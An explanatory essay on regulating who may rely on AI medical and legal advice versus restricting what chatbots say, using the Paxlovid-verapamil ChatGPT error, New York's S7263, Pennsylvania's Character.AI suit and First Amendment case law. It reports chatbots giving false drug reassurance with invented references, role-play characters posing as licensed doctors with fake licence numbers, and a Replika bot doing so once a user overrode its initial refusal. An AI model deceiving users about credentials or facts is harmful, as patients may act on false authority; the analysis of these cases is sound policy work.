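# Regulating who may rely on AI advice instead of what models may say

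## What does it mean to regulate reliance on advice instead of the advice itself?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, AI systems that write an answer to almost any question a person types. People now ask them things they used to ask doctors, pharmacists, lawyers and security consultants. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, by the health law researchers Etkin and Joralemon (2026), cites a national poll from that year in which roughly one in three US adults had consulted a chatbot about health in the previous twelve months. Some of the answers chatbots give are wrong, and some correct answers are dangerous when certain people use them.

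Governments and companies can limit the harm from AI advice by restricting what models may answer. Or they can leave the answers alone and make rules about which people and organisations may receive the advice, who may act on it, and who pays if it causes harm. Much of the law on medicines and the professions already works in the second way.

### From the developer to the patient

An AI answer often passes through several parties before it affects anyone. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a hospital, law firm or pharmacy chain. A professional who works there reads the answer and decides what to do about it, and that decision affects the patient or client.

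The European Union's AI Act assigns legal duties by similar roles, though it calls the developer a "provider". Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company is also a provider if it has someone else develop a system and markets it under its own name, so a pharmacy chain with its own-brand chatbot may be both provider and deployer. A deployer can be a single person, but not someone whose use is personal and non-professional. A self-employed pharmacist who consults ChatGPT at work is therefore a deployer, but a patient who consults it at home is not, which leaves only the developer and the patient in the chain.

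A rule can attach at five points along the chain.

| Where the rule attaches | Kind of rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Output restriction | A law, company policy or safeguard stops the model from giving a kind of answer, whoever asks |
| Who receives the answer | Access rule | Fuller answers go only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked |
| Who acts on the answer | Reliance rule | Only certain people may act on the advice, or only under set conditions |
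| The organisation using the system | Reliance rule, in the form of a deployer duty | The organisation must, for example, train its staff or have a person review the system's output |
| Who pays afterwards | Reliance rule, in the form of liability | The law decides who compensates the injured person |

Reliance rules, including deployer duties and liability, change what people may do with a model's answer and what happens to them if they use it badly. They leave the text of the answer as it is.

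### One wrong answer, five places for a rule

Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral treatment for COVID-19, contains ritonavir, which blocks an enzyme that the body uses to clear many other medicines, including verapamil, a common blood pressure drug. A patient who takes Paxlovid with verapamil can have too much verapamil in the blood, and their blood pressure can fall dangerously low.

In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University gave ChatGPT 39 real questions from the university's drug information service and judged 10 of its answers satisfactory (Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan, 2024, *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication-related questions*). Only eight answers came with references, and all eight included invented ones. One question was whether Paxlovid interacts with verapamil. The free version of ChatGPT answered that there were no reported interactions, according to *Failing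 to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023), a release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists.

The correct answer isn't a flat no. Pfizer's *PAXLOVID (nirmatrelvir tablets; ritonavir tablets) Prescribing Information* lists verapamil among the drugs that call for caution, monitoring and perhaps a lower dose. The combination can still be dangerous. Verapamil is a calcium channel blocker, a class that ranked second among the drugs involved in serious interactions with Paxlovid when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, in 2023.

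Chatbots have improved a good deal since then. In a later test that Drug Topics described in *Can ChatGPT Be Trusted to Provide Medication Information to Patients*, 222 of 240 answers about new medications were completely correct and none was completely wrong. The verapamil error is old, but it is still a useful case because nothing in the reply would have alerted a reader to the mistake.

Suppose two people receive that reply. One is a patient who takes verapamil and has just tested positive for COVID-19. The other is a pharmacist with a similar patient at the counter, asking for Paxlovid. The pharmacist's question is realistic. *Perception, concerns, and practice of ChatGPT among Egyptian pharmacists* reports that 131 of 428 surveyed pharmacists had used ChatGPT to look for drug interactions.

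An output restriction would act on the model's reply, usually by making the model refuse. The developer trains the model to decline a class of questions, or runs a filter that blocks them, and the user gets an apology or a suggestion to ask someone qualified. Some versions are softer. In the test that Drug Topics described, ChatGPT often lost marks on interactions because it told the patient to inform a doctor and did not list the drugs to worry about. Under a strict restriction, neither the patient nor the pharmacist would get an answer. The patient would avoid the false reassurance, and might then phone a pharmacist or just take the tablets. The pharmacist would look up the pair of drugs elsewhere. The restriction would also have to cover every question about drug interactions, including those the model answers correctly, since a developer who could tell in advance which answers were wrong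 would fix them.

An access rule separates the pharmacist from the patient before either gets an answer. OpenAI has a mild version of such a rule. In April 2026, it released a free edition of ChatGPT for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, according to *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (Optometry Times, 2026). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says users need a national provider number and a licence that an outside verification company can confirm. The pharmacist qualifies and gets answers with citations to medical literature, which she can open and check. The patient does not qualify, but she can still use ordinary ChatGPT.

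Access rules combine features of output restrictions and reliance rules. They change the model's answer, as output restrictions do, but they do so based on who is asking, which is the concern of reliance rules. Which kind they resemble more depends on what unverified users get. OpenAI's clinician edition gives pharmacists more and leaves patients with roughly what they had before. In security work, where the same technique can test a network or break into it, developers may withhold from unverified users what they give to verified ones, which is effectively an output restriction for people without credentials. Checking a licence also doesn't make the answer true. OpenAI tells clinicians that they remain responsible for every care decision and should verify what they read, so it pairs its access rule with a reliance rule.

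The plainest example of a reliance rule, professional licensing, has nothing to do with AI. A professional licence is a government's permission to do things that are forbidden to everyone else, such as prescribing medicines or representing clients in court. Applicants earn it through training and examinations, and the licensing body can take it away. A licence also limits what its holder may do. In the United States, pharmacists typically may not assess patients or prescribe on their own, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FDA Allows Pharmacists to Prescribe the COVID-19 Antiviral Paxlovid*. When FDA first authorised Paxlovid for emergency use, only doctors, advanced practice nurses and physician assistants could prescribe it. The agency added pharmacists, with conditions, in July 2022, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Is Paxlovid authorized under emergency use*.

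Those conditions, which FDA set out in *Frequently Asked Questions on the Emergency Use Authorization for Paxlovid* (2024), show how a rule about who may rely on advice can limit the harm from a bad answer. The pharmacist must have enough information to judge the patient's kidney and liver function, and a complete list of the patient's medicines, prescribed or not, to check for interactions. FDA suggests sources for that check, including the label and the University of Liverpool's interaction checker. Its *PAXLOVID Patient Eligibility Screening Checklist Tool for Prescribers* (2024) lists verapamil as a drug that a prescriber has to avoid, pause, adjust or monitor, and recommends talking to whoever prescribed it. If the verapamil needs changing, the pharmacist should refer the patient to a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant.

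A pharmacist who follows these steps will find the interaction whatever the chatbot told her, but one in a hurry may skip them, and FDA does not require anyone to use the checklist. Pharmacists' federal permission to prescribe Paxlovid is also temporary. It ends with the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 drugs on 29 June 2027, a date FDA announced on its *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* drugs page.

Patients are harder to regulate this way. A patient cannot prescribe Paxlovid for herself, so someone with a licence has to ask about her other medicines before she gets it. But if she forgot to mention verapamil, then asked a chatbot after she had the box, no rule about who may prescribe would apply to what she did next. The leaflet might not protect her either. Pfizer's patient guide names about forty medicines that nobody should take with Paxlovid, but the list omits verapamil, which calls for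 caution and not a ban. The guide does warn that the list is incomplete and asks patients to tell their healthcare provider about everything they take.

Etkin and Joralemon propose a partial remedy that again works through the professional. US hospital accreditation standards already expect clinicians to ask about every substance a patient is taking, including pills taken on a chatbot's advice. The standards do not clearly cover drugs that a patient has stopped taking, or is thinking of starting, on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon would have clinicians ask each patient directly whether a chatbot has given advice about medicines or symptoms, and record how the clinician dealt with the answer. The remedy depends on the patient having an appointment and answering truthfully.

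Suppose a pharmacy chain buys access to a model and puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their medicines. A deployer duty would fall on the chain, whatever the model can answer. The chain might have to get a pharmacist to check the chatbot's answers before customers see them, for instance, or keep records of what the system told people.

Developers already write such duties into their contracts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not suggest that the AI holds credentials, and they may not automate high-stakes medical or legal actions without human review. An unsupervised medicines chatbot on the chain's website would probably break these terms.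 The patient who asks ChatGPT about her own tablets would not break them, because she is not offering a tool to anyone.

A policy that regulates reliance can read like a restriction on outputs. OpenAI's 2025 wording barred "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* advised the law firm's clients that ChatGPT would still answer medical and legal questions as before, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported the same motive, a shift of responsibility to users. The 2026 wording is aimed more directly at deployers, but it is still a private contract. OpenAI can cut off a pharmacy chain that breaks it, though that doesn't help a customer who has already been harmed.

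Liability, the last of the five points, covers compensation. If the pharmacist accepted the chatbot's reply and the patient was harmed, the patient could sue for malpractice, claiming that the pharmacist caused the injury by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful member of the same profession would have done. A pharmacist who never checked the label would have a poor defence, because its most prominent warning is that prescribers should review all of a patient's medicines before prescribing.

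That warning exists partly because of the legal duty to warn. A company that sells a product must tell people about dangers it knows of or should know of, and can owe damages if it doesn't. In US drug law, the maker usually meets this duty by warning the prescriber rather than the patient, under the learned intermediary doctrine. If the patient relied on the chatbot with no professional involved, there may be no one to sue for malpractice, and any claim would have to be against the developer. Etkin and Joralemon consider the legal basis for such a claim unsettled. Until the courts settle it, the patient may well bear the loss.

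### The textbook and the prescription

Older law already separates access to information from permission to act on it, and reliance rules depend on the same distinction. Anyone may buy a pharmacology textbook or read Pfizer's prescribing information for Paxlovid online, including the table written for health professionals. But a patient needs a prescription to get the drug, and only certain people may write one. Those who favour reliance rules for AI would treat a chatbot's reply like a page of the textbook, letting people read it freely while regulating who may act on it.

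Etkin and Joralemon give reasons to doubt the comparison with textbooks. A chatbot fits its reply to the details a person types in, so the reply looks like individual medical counsel, which few readers would mistake a textbook for. Models also tend to go along with illogical requests, which researchers call sycophancy. Patients can question a chatbot at length, and they tend to resist a clinician's correction of advice they drew out themselves. Etkin and Joralemon cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from physicians' answers and trusted both about equally. They ask who should be accountable when the advice is wrong, but they do not argue for keeping patients away from it, as it may be all that some of them can get or afford.

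The comparison also has a more practical limit. A prescription works as a control because a licensed person can withhold the tablets, but people can follow plenty of advice without being given anything. If the chatbot had told the patient to stop her verapamil for five days while she took Paxlovid, she could have done so that evening without asking anyone.

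## Why not simply stop models from giving professional advice?

When a patient stops taking her verapamil on a chatbot's advice, the company that runs the chatbot is the only other party involved before she acts. A government that wants to prevent the harm, and not just compensate her for it, has to change what the chatbot tells her.

### The case for blocking answers

A refusal can prevent an injury that damages could only compensate for afterward. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If his account is right, money is a poor remedy for his injury.

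Blocking advice is also easier to enforce than limiting who may rely on it. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, and a regulator can test whether they comply by typing in questions. Nobody can monitor what millions of patients do at home with the answers.

A ban would also be consistent with the rest of licensing law. An unlicensed person who practices medicine in New York commits a crime, and it's hard to see why a company should be free to offer the same service through software, to far more people than any one person could reach.

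The argument is strongest for people in a mental health crisis, who may be least able to judge what they read. The American Psychological Association warned the US Federal Trade Commission that chatbots posing as therapists, and programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) traces the New York bill discussed below to that warning. Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul also signed a law prohibiting a dozen kinds of behaviour by companion chatbots towards anyone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). One of them, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild, is stating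 or implying that the chatbot has a professional relationship with the child.

Blocking a whole class of advice removes the right answers along with the wrong ones. The loss falls hardest on people with nobody else to ask, such as a tenant who faces eviction on Friday and can't pay a lawyer. Some of them will try another chatbot or an online forum, where the advice may be worse. A block also gives developers less reason to improve their models' advice, because the law forbids even correct answers.

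### New York's Senate Bill S7263

New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. Its original text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred companies from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would break the state's licensing laws if a person did it. The ban would have covered thirteen articles of the state's education law, which license professionals including doctors, pharmacists, nurses, psychologists, engineers and architects. It would also have covered practising law without a licence.

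The bill relied on existing offences to define professional advice, covering any reply that would be an offence if an unlicensed person gave it. This test gives odd results for Paxlovid and verapamil. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease or physical condition. A neighbour who wrongly says the two drugs don't interact has probably done none of those things, but one who takes questions about people's symptoms and tells a caller to stop verapamil for five days may well have. Because the test depends on how closely a reply resembles a professional's work and not on its accuracy, the ban might have missed ChatGPT's false reassurance and caught the advice to pause the drug, which is among the options FDA's checklist gives prescribers.

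The bill also did not explain what makes a response "substantive". In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie expected courts to struggle to separate general information from professional practice, since the existing cases concern human beings. The Bloomberg Government commentary *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) similarly objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends.

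The bill would have made a chatbot's "proprietor" responsible, meaning any person, business, institution or government body that owns, operates or deploys it. OpenAI would have been the proprietor of ChatGPT. Developers that license their technology to a proprietor were exempt, so if a pharmacy chain had built a medicines chatbot on OpenAI's model, the chain would have been responsible and OpenAI would not, though OpenAI has far more control over what the model has learned.

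Anyone could have sued a proprietor for actual damages, and a plaintiff who proved a wilful violation could also have recovered costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. Other plaintiffs would have had to pay their own lawyers, so those with small losses would have had little reason to sue. Perkins Coie thought the bill might do more to increase litigation than to curb unlicensed practice, and that companies might respond by heavily filtering their legal and health chatbots or withdrawing them.

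Under the bill, a proprietor could not escape liability merely by telling users that the chatbot wasn't human. The sponsors had reason to distrust such notices, which cost a company almost nothing. But the Business Council of New York State objected in its opposing memo, *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, that a proprietor could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and never claimed any credentials. The council called this strict liability for honest conduct.

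The council also warned that the ban could reach a doctor who drafts clinical notes with AI or a lawyer who uses it to analyse cases, because the text had no exemption for licensed users. That reading is open to doubt, because a human assistant who drafted the same notes for a doctor would commit no offence, so a court applying the borrowed test could have found no violation. Still, a hospital's lawyers would have been reluctant to rely on that argument.

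The sponsors gave two accounts of the bill's purpose. A committee announcement, New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026), presented it as a way to stop AI from impersonating professionals. Yolin quotes a much broader stated justification, that the bill "ensures professional advice is provided only by human professionals". The original text fits the broader aim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of lawyers supported the bill but worried that covering so many professions at once could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It recommended starting with the areas where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake, as states that began with mental health had done.

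An amendment on 26 May 2026 removed the ban on substantive advice from Gonzalez's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The bill now prohibits an "operator" from knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner of a covered profession. "Operator" replaces the term "proprietor" and still excludes developers that license out their technology. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is still no defence. Although its title still refers to "liability for damages", the bill would no longer let injured users sue. Instead, the attorney general would enforce it and could seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

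The amended bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* tracking page, the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, as it did with the earlier version in June 2025. The Assembly's companion bill reached its third reading, the stage before a vote, on 1 June. If the two houses don't pass the measure before the 2025–2026 session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

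### Banning the false doctor

Pennsylvania has acted against impersonation without passing a new statute. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already had about 45,500 interactions with the character.

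The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she said that was within her remit as a doctor. She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be registered in Britain, then said she was also licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

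The state argues that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor when it talks to the public. It relies on the Medical Practice Act, which Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* notes is decades old and not specific to AI. Under that act, a court can order someone to stop practising without proof that any individual was injured. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that the state wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The court had made no finding against the company when Duane Morris wrote about the suit that month.

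False credentials are more a problem with role-playing services than with general chatbots. In a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, chatbots on five role-playing and companion sites gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White 2026, *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*). ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions. A character on the companion app Replika at first said it couldn't give advice and suggested a healthcare provider, but it gave a false licence number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

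The Replika exchange would be a hard case under New York's amended bill, which protects an operator when the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing the terms of service or the safeguards". A company with working safeguards deserves that protection. But because the exception also covers terms of service, another company could ban doctor characters in its terms, leave its software unchanged and blame the user.

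A ban on impersonating professionals does little damage to useful advice, since a chatbot can explain a drug interaction without claiming to be a pharmacist. For the same reason, it does little to prevent bad advice, such as ChatGPT's false answer about verapamil, which came with no claim to a licence. People may not need credentials to be persuaded anyway. In an experiment that Etkin and Joralemon cite, lay readers trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as physicians' answers.

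### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

In autumn 2025, reports spread that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving professional advice. They were based on a clause in its usage policies that restricts tailored advice requiring a licence. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots showing the same restriction in March 2025. OpenAI's change log describes the revision of 29 October 2025 as a move to one set of policies for all its products.

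The misreading is understandable, because the clause names the same kind of advice as the original S7263. But it binds OpenAI's customers, not the model. A landlord's agent who used ChatGPT to give tenants tailored legal advice would have breached it, but a tenant who asked about her own lease would not, since she would only have been receiving advice. Bloomberg Government quotes Brenda Leong, a lawyer who directs an AI practice, on the view behind such terms, which is that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". The disclaimer rule in S7263 instead keeps the responsibility with the company.

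| Rule | What it forbids | Who answers for a breach | Effect on a wrong reply from ChatGPT about verapamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7263, original text | Substantive advice that would be an offence if an unlicensed person gave it | The chatbot's proprietor, to anyone harmed | Covered only if the reply amounts to practising a profession |
| S7263, amended text | Impersonating a licensed professional | The chatbot's operator, to the attorney general | None |
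| Pennsylvania's reading of its Medical Practice Act | Letting a chatbot hold itself out as a licensed doctor | The company running the chatbot, to the State Board of Medicine | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | Giving tailored advice that requires a licence with no professional involved | The customer, who may lose access | None when the patient asks for herself |

Only the original version of S7263 would have restricted advice itself, and even that bill might not have covered the verapamil reply. A general ban on professional advice would also face First Amendment objections.

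### When is blocking better than answering?

Whether to block answers depends mostly on how often they are right and how much harm comes from acting on a wrong one. The calculation below uses illustrative inputs, not data from a study, to compare three policies: answering everyone, letting only people who can check an answer rely on it, and blocking the answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
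| a | Chance that the answer is right | 0.9 or 0.99 |
| b | Benefit of acting on a right answer | 1 |
| h | Harm of acting on a wrong answer | 20 |
| p | Share of askers who can check the answer | 0.2 |
| c | Chance that a check catches an error | 0.8 |
| e | Share of the other askers who act on the answer despite the rule | 0.1 |

If the model answers everyone, the average asker gains b whenever the answer is right. A wrong answer does harm unless the asker can check it and the check works, which happens with probability p·c. The value per question is therefore

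a·b − (1 − a)·h·(1 − p·c)

Under a reliance rule, the people who can check use the answer freely. Most of the others don't act on it and so gain and lose nothing, but a share e of them ignore the rule and take the full risk. The value per question is

p·[a·b − (1 − a)·h·(1 − c)] + (1 − p)·e·[a·b − (1 − a)·h]

Blocking is worth 0, because nobody receives an answer.

| Policy | Value when 90% of answers are right | Value when 99% are right |
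|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | −0.78 | 0.82 |
| Reserve reliance to those who can check | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

At 90% accuracy, answering everyone does more harm than good, and a reliance rule is only slightly better than blocking advice. At 99% accuracy, answering everyone is worth over three times as much as the reliance rule, which now keeps most people from answers that would help them on average.

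Answering everyone becomes better than reserving reliance for people who can check once the advice is accurate enough that people who can't check also gain on average. Their expected benefit a·b exceeds their expected harm (1 − a)·h only when a is greater than h/(b + h), which is 20/21 or 95.2%. The value of answering everyone minus the value of the reliance rule is (1 − p)·(1 − e)·[a·b − (1 − a)·h], which is positive only above the same threshold. So the choice between those two policies doesn't depend on how good people's checks are or how many people can check, though the number who can check does affect the size of the difference. People who can check gain once accuracy passes 80%, so if everyone obeyed the reliance rule, it would be the best of the three policies between 80% and 95.2%. If one in ten of the people who can't check ignored it, the rule would beat a block only above about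 89.6%.

How accurate a model must be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, as might be true of a question about a parking fine, a person who can't check the answer benefits on average once accuracy passes 67%. If it does a hundred times as much harm, accuracy must pass 99%. A ban on everything that resembles professional practice treats both cases the same way.

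Accuracy is harder to measure than it looks from the formula. In the test that Drug Topics described, 92.5% of the answers were completely correct and the rest were partly correct. With h at 20, the chatbot is below the 95.2% threshold if every partly correct answer counts as an error, and well above it if none does. A partly correct answer might have left out something as important as verapamil, or something trivial.

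The reliance rule is only slightly better than blocking at 90%, and that advantage depends on people following the rule. If 12% of those who can't check ignored it instead of 10%, its value would fall just below zero. At 50%, its value would be −0.34. For a drug that only a pharmacist can hand over, 10% may be too high. For advice to stop taking tablets that are already in the house, even 50% may be too low, because the patient can stop without anyone's help. If everyone who can't check ignored the rule (e = 1), its value would equal that of answering everyone. The case for blocking is strongest when answers are often wrong, mistakes are serious, and no one has to dispense or approve anything before the person acts.

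But people also evade blocks. If one in ten blocked askers got equally unreliable advice from another chatbot, blocking would be worth about −0.08 at 90% accuracy, worse than the reliance rule with the same rate of evasion.

The arithmetic gives a refused question a value of zero, but the person might see a doctor, which is better, or do nothing about a symptom that needs treatment, which may be much worse. It leaves out the time and expense of checking an answer, and it assumes that no one rejects a right answer by mistake. Accuracy here means the accuracy of the reply a person receives, and lay users who leave out an important detail may get worse replies than a test would predict. The arithmetic also leaves out harm to other people, even though a correct answer about how to break into a network may be more dangerous than a wrong one. It adds everyone's gains and losses together, too. At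 99% accuracy, people who can't check gain 0.79 each on average, but one in a hundred of them still loses 20 and may ask who will compensate them.

### Lawsuits or rules in advance

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways of reducing harm. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid causing injuries because it expects to pay for them, while regulation imposes requirements before anyone is hurt. Shavell identified four considerations that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

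Shavell's analysis favours liability where private parties know more about a risk than the government does, because they can choose precautions that a regulator wouldn't think of. A developer can see what people ask its chatbot and how it replies, which no state licensing board can. The legislators who drafted S7263 had this difficulty when they tried to describe dangerous answers in advance and ended up with the word "substantive". However, developers rarely learn what the patient did next.

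A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, which is an argument for regulation. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. Someone who wins a judgment against such a company may collect very little. Attorneys general can still press for changes in how the business runs. Two days after the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the court that any sale must address child safety and chatbots posing as doctors.

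Liability also deters poorly when wrongdoers expect not to be sued, as they may if harm is spread thinly over many people or its cause is hard to trace. A patient who faints after following a chatbot's bad advice may blame a virus instead. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The best-known case, a Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies over her son's death, lasted two years and ended in a settlement with no ruling on fault. The lack of liability findings could mean that the claims are weak or hard to bring. States have begun to act where individuals can't easily do so. Levy reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

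Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because the legal system spends money only when someone has been hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. The original S7263 would have lost much of that advantage by leaving each court to work out what counted as professional practice. Under the amended bill, courts would instead decide whether the chatbot posed as a licensed professional, which is much cheaper to determine.

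Shavell's criteria apply to reliance rules as much as to limits on output. Liability suits hospitals and large law firms fairly well, because they know their own work, have money or insurance, and have patients or clients who can identify them. It suits a small company that runs an anonymous chatbot character much less well. Shavell expected the best arrangement to combine liability and regulation, since neither deals with all four problems. Medicine already combines them, because a doctor needs a licence before she sees a patient and can be sued for malpractice afterwards.

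## Does free speech law treat rules on advice and rules on reliance differently?

United States law treats rules on advice and rules on reliance differently, although the line between them is hard to place for AI. Under the First Amendment, a state that forbids chatbots to discuss drug interactions has to defend that rule as a limit on speech. A ban on unlicensed people dispensing drugs needs no such defense, because dispensing is conduct. Personal advice is harder to classify, since a lawyer or counsellor may do the whole job by talking.

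The First Amendment binds only governments, so OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse medical questions, or limit its customers by contract, without raising a constitutional issue.

### How strictly courts review a rule

In the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the latest of the four cases below, Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the general principle that how much a government has to prove depends on what its rule regulates.

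| What the rule regulates | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's point of view | Almost nothing will do | A counsellor may support one goal a client has, but not the opposite goal |
| The subject of the speech ("content based") | Strict scrutiny: the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | A ban on discussing a particular topic |
| Speech, whatever its subject or message ("content neutral") | Intermediate scrutiny: the rule advances an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary | A noise limit on loudspeakers |
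| Conduct, with a side effect on speech | Usually much less, sometimes only a rational link to a legitimate aim | A ban on outdoor fires that also stops a protester from burning a flag |

Most disputes over professional advice concern the last row, because a state would much rather defend a rule about conduct than one about speech. Gorsuch allowed states to call a rule a conduct rule in two situations. In one, the speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, is integral to a separate unlawful act. In the other, the government has reasons for the rule that are unrelated to what anyone is saying, as with the ban on fires.

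### Newsletters and pregnancy clinics

Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advice company until 1981, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked its registration. He had been convicted of misappropriating a client's money and of tampering with evidence to hide a fraud. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular stocks, including one with between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the First Amendment question. It read the Investment Advisers Act as a law about personalised advice and found that his newsletters fell within the Act's exception for genuine publications of general circulation.

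Justice Byron White, joined by two other members of the Supreme Court, would have decided the constitutional question, and his answer has remained influential. White wrote that someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgement for that client is practising a profession, and the government may require a licence. Without that personal connection, he wrote, a licence requirement is a restraint on publishing.

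Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial court barred him from advising them by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on personalised telephone advice. A chatbot resembles both the newsletter and the hotline, because anyone can sign up for it but it answers one person's question about her own tablets. White's test depends on whether the speaker purports to exercise judgement for someone whose circumstances he knows. A patient can type her circumstances into ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that ChatGPT purports to exercise judgement for her.

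Lower courts later developed White's idea into a category of "professional speech" with weaker protection. The Supreme Court rejected the category in 2018, in a case known as NIFLA. California required licensed clinics for pregnant women to post a notice about free or low-cost contraceptives and abortions, and unlicensed clinics to post one saying they had no licence. The clinics won by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion left professionals with ordinary First Amendment protection, with two exceptions. States may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they may regulate professional conduct even if the rule incidentally affects speech.

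The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, writing for SCOTUSblog, finds NIFLA hard to reconcile with the Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which let Pennsylvania require doctors to give abortion patients certain information. His objection matters for AI because a rule that makes a chatbot display a warning falls under the same exception for disclosures. The warning "This is a machine and has no medical licence" is factual and hard to dispute, but a warning that AI medical advice is dangerous might not be.

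### Legal volunteers and talk therapy

Debt collection cases make up about a quarter of all suits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of them the defendant loses by default after never responding. The state offers a one-page form with boxes to tick, but some boxes concern matters such as unconscionability and laches (a defence based on the creditor's delay). The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a South Bronx pastor, John Udo-Okon, to give people free advice on which boxes to tick. Everyone involved agreed that this would be unauthorised practice of law.

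In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), New York argued that its rules on legal advice regulated the work of applying legal knowledge to a client's case, which comes before any speech. The Second Circuit disagreed, because Upsolve's volunteers would break the law only when they told a client what they thought. But the court also held that the rules were content neutral and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny. They cover advice to creditors and debtors alike, leave people free to publish legal guides, and depend on the speech's "purpose, focus, and circumstance".

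The case went back to Judge Lewis Kaplan, who dismissed it in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his decision. Kaplan wrote that Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defence. It could not advise a particular person about a particular lawsuit, because that is where bad advice is "most likely to be relied upon and thereby cause harm". His reasoning is close to the reasoning behind reliance rules, although the rule he upheld restricts the person who gives advice, not the person who acts on it.

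Three weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*. Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor there, uses only conversation with her clients. Colorado called these conversations treatment, and the lower courts accepted that the law regulated professional conduct and needed only a rational basis. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. It held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated only speech and discriminated by viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to avoid one. It sent the case back for more rigorous review without striking the law down.

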